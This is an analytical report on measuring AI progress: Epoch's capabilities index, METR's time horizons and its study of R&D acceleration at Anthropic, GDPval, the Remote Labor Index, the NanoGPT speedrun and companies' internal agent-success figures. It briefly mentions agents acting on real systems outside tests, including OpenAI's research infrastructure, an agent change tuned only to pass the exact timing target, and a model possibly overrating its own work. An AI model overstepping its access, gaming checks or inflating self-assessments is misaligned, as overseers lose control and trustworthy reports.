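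A single score also hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, extends the statistical model to four abilities per test-taker, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. According to the post, Epoch's own analysis found more than one dimension in the scores even among AI models. Two models with equal scores may therefore be good at different things. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its field.

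### The frontier from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra give the following scores for leading models. The last column is calculated from the release months.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11.6 |
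| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 15.7 |

Rates calculated from one model to the next are rough, because a new leader may be well above the trend or barely on it. Epoch estimates the trend from many more models. Using data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had grown by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Its later estimate, using data up to 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's own figure is slightly higher, at 16.4.

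A 15-point gain on the index would raise a model's score from 50% to 77% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, and from 50% to 96% on one with ARC-AGI's slope. A steady rise in the index can therefore look like slow progress on one benchmark and a sudden breakthrough on another.

The acceleration in 2024 is large, but these figures show little sign of a second acceleration among public models. The two Epoch estimates are almost the same, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was only slightly faster than either estimate.

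### From index points to task length

According to one rule of thumb, a model's 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months. The other two estimates, 14 and 16.4 points a year, give doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months. All three are close to the 4.2 months that the UK AI Security Institute found for METR's 80% horizons. This agreement does not independently confirm the pace, though, because fitting such a rule requires models with known horizons.

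METR's corrected 50% horizons allow a rough check, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Between GPT-4 and o1, the horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes and the index rose by 16.5 points, or 5.0 points per doubling. Between o1 and GPT-5, the horizon rose to three hours and the index rose by 7.7 points, or only 3.5 points per doubling. At 3.5 points per doubling, a gain of 15 points a year would mean the horizon doubles every 2.8 months. GPT-5's horizon is uncertain enough that the true figure could still be five points per doubling, but the check shows how much the result depends on the models chosen.

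For newer models, the rule is an extrapolation. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points above GPT-5, so the rule predicts a horizon about 10.6 times as long. Since GPT-5's horizon at 50% success is three hours, GPT-6 Astra's would be about 32 hours, twice the longest horizon that METR's TH1.1 suite can measure reliably.

The link could also fail to hold because the two measures test different things. A model that improves at mathematics may gain five points without getting any better at long projects, and better memory handling in the harness could lengthen an agent's horizon without changing its scores on short questions. If one developer trains mainly for long coding tasks and another for a broad range of exams, the same number of points will correspond to different horizons.

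### METR's study inside Anthropic

Public scores leave out unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used Anthropic's internal data to examine whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any change was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

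Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could access, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, records of code output and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models, so it relied on data that Anthropic chose to provide.

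METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to the third-party notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method, using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the internal and public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. METR avoided this problem by comparing growth rates within AECI.

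METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's model card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models. These models also change the shape of the curve. With only the public models, thezvi notes, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

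METR's factor of 1.9 is easy to confuse with Epoch's 90% acceleration, which is the same factor. Epoch measured the best public models and dated the acceleration to April 2024. METR compares Anthropic's growth since October 2025 with a period that began in March 2024, so nearly all of METR's slower period falls within Epoch's faster one.

METR's interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* METR's caution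 that messier work, which is harder to grade, may not have sped up as much.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

### What caused the acceleration

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which is a share of the speedup and not of Anthropic's research. If the pace doubled and the contributions add up, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and Anthropic would have progressed 1.2 times as fast as before without it. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and did little fully autonomous research. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

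The case that AI caused the acceleration rests partly on ruling out training compute as the cause. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* had suggested that Anthropic might have trained Mythos Preview with more compute than its usual trend would predict, in which case the jump could be temporary. The post relied on a guess at the amount of compute. METR saw internal figures and says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

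METR also found the interviews and surveys, which are weaker evidence, consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait days for an experiment to finish.

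The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation, based on spending and other inputs. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since a company can also hire more researchers, buy more data or run more experiments. METR had figures for headcount and several kinds of compute, but it lists non-AI factors among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The two explanations also overlap, because when Anthropic spends more on running its own agents, an economist may count the money as an extra input, while METR would count the resulting progress as due to AI. Separating them would require knowing what the same money would have achieved without the agents.

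Anthropic may also have been partly catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. A slow start by Anthropic could produce such a gap. In a hypothetical case where its scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, its own acceleration would be 1.9 times. If the industry had already been gaining 13.6 points a year, 19 points would be only 1.4 times the industry's earlier rate.

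METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress at the time, which would make the later growth look too fast. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure. *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the opposite concern, that Anthropic may optimise heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores on its own index. Anthropic could be tuning lightly to public benchmarks and heavily to internal ones, because most of the benchmarks in AECI are not public.

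Catching up does not explain all of the acceleration, since even 1.4 times is an acceleration. But it makes Anthropic's results weaker evidence about the industry, and it makes the estimate of AI's share less certain. If part of the measured acceleration comes from an unusually slow start, AI can have caused at most the rest.

METR also says its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates may have risen further in recent months and automating more research tasks could speed up progress again. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

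Outsiders can check little of this reasoning. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data METR saw and, according to thezvi, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

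Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish called the details commercially sensitive in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, promised a separate analysis by Anthropic, and acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

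## Open-ended projects judged by people

The growth rates in the last two sections come mostly from tasks that a program can score. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. Naam sees a selection bias, because benchmarks that need automatic scoring favour clear-cut tasks over the messy parts of a job.

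A program can score work only if somebody can write down in advance what counts as success. For a bug fix, the tests do this. For a market report, a program can check that the figures add up, but not whether the report answers the question the client needed answered. Many reports would be acceptable, and two competent people may disagree about which is better. Other work can be judged only after a long time. For example, nobody knows whether a new research direction was a good choice until people have pursued it for months.

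Researchers therefore have people judge the work instead of a test suite. An expert can grade it against a standard, such as whether they would use it. In a blind comparison, the expert sees an agent's work next to a professional's without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. This guards against prejudice for or against machines, but a win does not show that either piece is good enough to use. Researchers can also compare how much money a person and an agent would each need to achieve the same improvement.

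### METR's judgement tasks

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that required judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task is demanding because a good evaluation has to measure something that matters, be hard to cheat on and separate strong models from weak ones. METR's staff design evaluations themselves, so they can recognise a design they would want to run.

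According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The article does not define the bar, but the two statements are compatible if the bar is lower than usefulness, for example if a design only has to be coherent and feasible. The safest reading is that the designs improved within a year but METR's staff still did not find them useful.

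In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task has no answer key, so a natural measure is how closely a model's scores match those of careful human raters. Those raters will not agree perfectly with one another, which limits how well any model can do and makes small differences between models hard to detect.

Evaluation design and the scoring of arguments are only two kinds of judgement, and METR's researchers are one group of graders with particular needs. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows improvement, but these ratings have no unit from which to calculate a doubling time.

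METR had also tested Opus 5.5 before this update. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a report on the model dated 22 September 2026, which METR produced with the model's developer. METR runs such evaluations to learn what models can do autonomously and to try out arrangements for outside testing.

### Unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 larger projects: research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

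Because the questions were unpublished, a model could not copy the answers from its training data. The original authors also know better than anyone where the difficulties lie, although people who have spent months on one approach may judge another harshly. The larger weakness is the sample of only two papers. If authors accepted half of such results, both papers would still be rejected a quarter of the time. With a 78% acceptance rate, this would still happen about 5% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can do the engineering without producing acceptable research than of how often this happens.

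### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two larger projects cover work outside AI research, and their results seem at first to conflict. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks include producing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote them, based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional. Another expert in the same occupation compares that deliverable with a model's, without knowing which is which.

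At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These scores count ties in the model's favour, so a model that matched professionals would score above 50%. If graders called a tenth of all comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, for example, the model would score 55%. Two experts who looked at the same pair of deliverables agreed only about 71% of the time. Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not the effect of preferences that graders share, such as a liking for neat formatting.

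The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, appeared a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, video animation, game development and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was about 29 hours. People compare an AI agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%.

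GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on more than a third of GDPval's deliverables but completed fewer than one in fifty freelance projects. Some of the gap arises because most GDPval deliverables are documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many freelance projects require video, sound or 3D models, which language models handle less well.

The unit of success also differs. A GDPval task specifies one deliverable and supplies the material for it. A freelance project may need several files that fit together, and a client can reject the whole project because one is missing or corrupt. Suppose a project has four parts and a model has a 38.8% chance of doing each one acceptably, the same as GPT-5's score on GDPval. If the parts are independent, the model will get all four right 2.3% of the time, close to the 1.7% GPT-5 achieved on the freelance projects. The example is invented and real errors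 are not independent, but it shows that both scores could be right.

Graders on the Remote Labor Index agreed with one another about 94% of the time, far more than on GDPval, partly because so many projects failed in obvious ways. Agreement may fall as agents improve and more decisions become close. All these success rates on freelance projects come from 2025 agents, so they are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would achieve.

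### The expenditure horizon

Neither index takes much account of the cost of the agent's work. METR (2026) compares the improvement an agent and a person can each achieve with the same budget. Let *A*(*x*) be the improvement from spending *x* dollars on the agent, and *H*(*x*) the improvement from spending *x* dollars on human work. METR calls the budget at which *A*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) the expenditure horizon. The agent is better value for budgets below the horizon, and the person is better value for budgets above it.

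The definition assumes that agents start fast and then fall behind people, as earlier tests had found. METR compares optimisation to picking apples to explain why an agent that beats a person at $1,000 would not achieve twice the gain if run twice. An agent that can reach only the low branches strips them quickly, leaving nothing there for a second run. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. If an agent could reach every branch, the curves for agents and people might never cross, in which case there would be no expenditure horizon.

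A company should also stop paying for the agent before the horizon, at the point where the next dollar would buy the same improvement from the agent or a person, because the saving is largest there. By the horizon, the agent's total improvement has cost as much as a person's would have, so there is no saving left. METR calls the maximum saving the "cost saving", but uses the horizon because it is easier to estimate.

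METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors (GPUs). Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. A program measures the time, but METR needed people to determine how much effort human progress takes and whether the agents' changes were worth keeping.

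### The price of a 1% speed-up

METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They estimated that the six records had taken about 140 hours and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 use the code and discussion to estimate the effort behind every record. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records from the interviews. For example, it estimated about seven hours for a small patch that had taken one contributor 40 hours. METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 to correct this, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

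The correction is based on six records, and its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62. The cost of a 1% speed-up could therefore be from about $1,600 to $3,900, even if the two contributors remembered their hours correctly. They may also have left out many hours. One of them estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussion, separate from his work on particular records. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that they reported for the six records.

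The estimate leaves out what people spent on GPUs, while the agents' costs include GPU spending. This omission matters less because each contributor had spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing across all his records. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

### What the agents achieved

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Because training times vary by chance, METR then reran the solutions that seemed faster. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to make progress, but the reruns showed no improvement, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300.

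Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest run and found a speed-up of about 1.5%. Human work to achieve the same speed-up would cost $3,750 at METR's rate, so if the model used its full $10,000 budget, it cost nearly three times as much as a person. GPT-5.5 reached about 1%. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a more efficient harness would reduce the cost without producing much larger speed-ups.

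The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. METR recalculated them at two other prices. Dividing each horizon by the price gives the speed-ups in the table.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speed-up there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speed-up there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
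| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

At the lowest price, Opus 4.8's horizon is one twenty-seventh of the main estimate and falls below GPT-5.5's. At the highest price, it is more than four times the main estimate and exceeds the $10,000 limit on a run. The speed-up barely changes between the second and third rows, because by then the agents were finding almost nothing new. The speed-up estimate of about 1 to 1.5% is therefore more robust than the horizon estimate of $3,300.

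The timing program accepted some changes that a person would not. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review ten changes by the two best models, and he would have merged seven. Those seven accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves useful speed-ups of about 0.9% and 0.5%. He rejected one of the others, which froze part of the network once the model was very close to the target, because it suited only that exact target.

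His favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading the training data, which it found by studying its own timing logs. He described most of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of a few settings. People more often changed the network's architecture or the surrounding system, and those changes are more likely to carry over to other projects.

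METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the speedrun, compared with roughly $250,000 of human work over two years. The experiment did not test people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them. It also covered only one small problem. Each model was run once, so the experiment cannot show how much a model's results vary between runs.

When METR started agents from a much older record, it found signs that they had seen later solutions in training, which would inflate their results. Starting from a recent record avoids this problem, but at least one recent record already contained an AI-generated improvement, so some of the easy improvements may already have been made.

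### Results from newer models

The models in METR's experiment are no longer the strongest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* includes all three. It reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that concerns the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training. The scores give each model's best validated result as the share of a fixed gap it closed:

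| Model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% |

Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's experiment. Based on the raw scores, it had closed about 41% of the gap after 24 hours, half of what it eventually closed in an 8.7-day run.

These results cannot be converted into expenditure horizons without knowing what human progress on the same problem costs. Each result is also a model's best from several runs, which favours models with more attempts or more varied ones. Even so, the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is large enough that METR's $3,300 should not be taken as the limit for current agents.

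## What agents do at work inside companies

Researchers chose the projects in the experiments above partly because people could compare the results. Employees, by contrast, give agents whatever they need done, so their requests are often vague and sometimes impossible. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published figures on how their own agents handle such work. The companies counted different things, and at OpenAI and Anthropic an AI system made some of the ratings.

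### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September 2026 and an update on 18 November. The data come from coding-agent sessions in its research organisation, which includes infrastructure engineers and project managers as well as scientists. They cover most of the organisation's agent use.

For the September report, OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a person, without timing anyone, and grouped the tasks by that estimate. An agentic classifier then judged the outcomes. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and its chart omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

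Leaving out uncertain outcomes can bias a success rate in either direction. Suppose the classifier cannot label 30% of tasks as successes or failures, and agents succeed on 46% of the rest. The success rate for all tasks could then be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The classifier may also label some failures as successes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished may contain serious mistakes.

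The November update gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This standard excludes much useful work. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, but an agent that finishes a long job after one correction may still have saved a researcher most of a day. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports, so percentages from the two reports are not directly comparable.

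Success rates also leave out side effects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes incident reports from 2026 in which agents acted on real systems outside tests, including OpenAI's research infrastructure.

### Which tasks agents finish

The figures differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines figures from OpenAI and TechRadar with two from the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which cover technical questions and training environments. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are narrower tasks.

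| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The estimates for monitoring and for inference code (the software that runs finished models) cover 1 August to 18 October. Some of the spread may come from task length, since answering a technical question probably takes less time than building a new training environment. The ranking also doesn't fit the idea that agents are simply best at work a program can check, because code is easier to test than an answer to a colleague's question. However, a classifier may be more likely to miss a wrong answer than code that fails to run, which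 would inflate the scores for questions.

These differences matter for the trend because researchers may have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI warns. If a team gives its agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference-code tasks, the agents succeed on 52% of them at the rates in the table. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, success rises to 63% with no change in the model.

OpenAI's September report contains some evidence of such a shift. The company sorted its agents' output tokens using Epoch AI's classification of research work, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably monitoring and technical help, where agents succeed most often. High-level planning remained a minimal share.

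But researchers also gave agents longer and higher-level tasks over the year. If the tasks within each length band became harder too, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved. OpenAI's figures do not separate the change in agents from the change in tasks, but the company could do so by running its March agents on a sample of October's tasks.

Interviews with researchers suggest that agents contribute few of the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that, for GPT-6 Astra, researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, researchers working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training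 and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

Use has grown faster than success rates. OpenAI values it at the list prices that outside customers pay:

| Daily use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

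EconoTimes points out that part of the increase may reflect more expensive models and changes to the harness. Running time doesn't depend on prices. In October, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. But running time also includes hours in which an agent makes no progress.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, a researcher indifferent to the first trade thinks that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The answers are hypothetical and come from people who like the tools, but the implied gain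 is still far smaller than the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls.

Inside OpenAI, posts have declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and to OpenAI's knowledge the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Attendance has also fallen at office hours that several teams held for researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This evidence doesn't depend on a classifier or a survey, and it fits the high success rate for technical questions.

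### Anthropic's index and Google's chart

By Anthropic's measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains that Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses, repairs and tests a broken data pipeline, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

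The index weights each task by human working time, so one eight-hour task counts as much as 16 half-hour tasks. Claude made some of the ratings, and a model may rate its own work too highly or miss the parts of a job it cannot do. Either error would raise the index.

The definition may also explain part of the steep rise. If "most" means more than half, a model that goes from doing 45% of a typical task to 55% will suddenly lead a large share of the work, though its contribution has grown by only about a fifth. The index is therefore a poor measure of how fast Claude's abilities grew between February and August.

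Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents are weaker. OpenAI's figure is the share of delegated tasks that succeed, while Anthropic's is a share of all its research and development, including work that nobody gives to Claude. If staff at both companies delegated half of their work, measured by time, and agents succeeded on half of that, OpenAI could report 50% and Anthropic 25% for identical agents. OpenAI also counts only success without intervention, whereas Anthropic allows for supervision.

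Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Google collected the data on its own agents, and the chart covers a single period, so it cannot show a trend. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Google's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam uses these records to argue that METR's chart, and the forecasts that extend it, greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. He also predicts horizons from ECI scores, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. This gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the horizons he gets from the records. By his estimate, the original scenario in *AI 2027*, a forecast published in 2025, is too high by a factor of more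 than 100.

Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to 16 minutes to allow for failures that are not the agent's fault, such as ambiguous or unsolvable requests and tool errors. Some allowance is reasonable, because a few impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon a great deal. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.45, that cuts the 80% horizon by about two-thirds but the 50% horizon by only 30%. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, so a comparison at 80% exaggerates the difference between the benchmark and real work unless the adjustment is right.

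OpenAI's results on longer tasks provide a check. Agents completed 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, whose midpoint is about 2.8 hours on the logarithmic scale that METR uses. METR's curve, drawn through that point and 80% at 16 minutes, has a slope of 0.45 and reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours. However, Naam corrected the 16-minute figure for faulty requests and tools, while OpenAI's 46% is uncorrected. If a tenth of the longer tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 51% of the rest, and the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 hours.

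The gap is smaller at 50% success, but the 32 hours estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra from its ECI score is still about 15 times 2.2 hours.

Part of that gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, while experts who know the code could be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI says only that its estimate is the time "a human would take". If that human is one of its own researchers, a task it lists at 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. Dividing by ten reduces Naam's gaps from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold, and the gap at 50% success to 1.5-fold. But ten is the top of the range, and if experts are three times as fast, the gap at OpenAI is still 11-fold at 80% success and 5-fold at 50%.

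Naam also claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. One reply is that staff delegate harder work as agents improve, so the success rate rises more slowly than it would on a fixed set of tasks. METR's suite does not have this problem between revisions, because its tasks stay the same.

The trend also depends on the success rate. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two length bands, without any adjustment, gives these rough horizons for March and October:

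| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve, so the 50% horizon grew quickly while the 80% horizon barely moved. A doubling every five months is close to the 4.7 months calculated earlier from METR's corrected horizons for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On this evidence, Naam is right that reliability on short tasks has lagged, but agents at OpenAI have improved on longer tasks at nearly the pace measured on METR's benchmark.

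The 80% row is much less certain than the 50% row, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than either band. OpenAI's percentages are whole numbers, and rounding alone could change the 80% result to anything from a slight decline to a doubling every six months. With the same rounding, the 50% horizon could double every four to six months or so. Both rows would also change if OpenAI's staff had delegated the same kinds of task throughout.

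### Use outside the AI companies

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's employees used, 63% at other organisations and 16.5% among individual customers. OpenAI's staff are unusual users because cost, access and training hardly limit them. At the other organisations, only about 17% of active ChatGPT and Codex users used Codex at all, up from almost none in August 2025, but agents produce so much text that a minority of users can account for most of the tokens.

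People outside OpenAI do ask agents for substantial work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take a person over an hour. Frequent users could meet that threshold even if they rarely made such requests. If only 1% of requests were that long, someone who made 120 requests would have a 70% chance of making at least one. The figure also includes requests whether or not Codex completed them.

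### From code to finished software

A company can pay for a lot of agent time without finishing more work, so researchers have also measured what programmers produce. A 2025 randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The developers used early-2025 models, and the result no longer describes current tools.

METR's *Progress Report* (February 2026) reported that more recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds those five, they will appear to gain nothing from AI.

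Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure of the time saved. If three tasks would take 90 minutes each by hand, and agents finish all three in parallel in two hours, each task takes longer but the developer saves two and a half hours. METR has therefore been exploring other methods, such as automated analysis of transcripts of agent sessions.

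Researchers can count output instead of timing individual tasks. A study by He and colleagues found that the number of pull requests was 2.09 times its baseline. But a pull request is a proposal to change the code, and the count can double because programmers split their work into smaller pieces or submit more changes that reviewers reject. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers would not merge many of the pull requests that pass SWE-bench's tests.

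Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases to users by only 30%. The extra code may have little value, or it may be waiting for people to review it, test it and decide what to ship.

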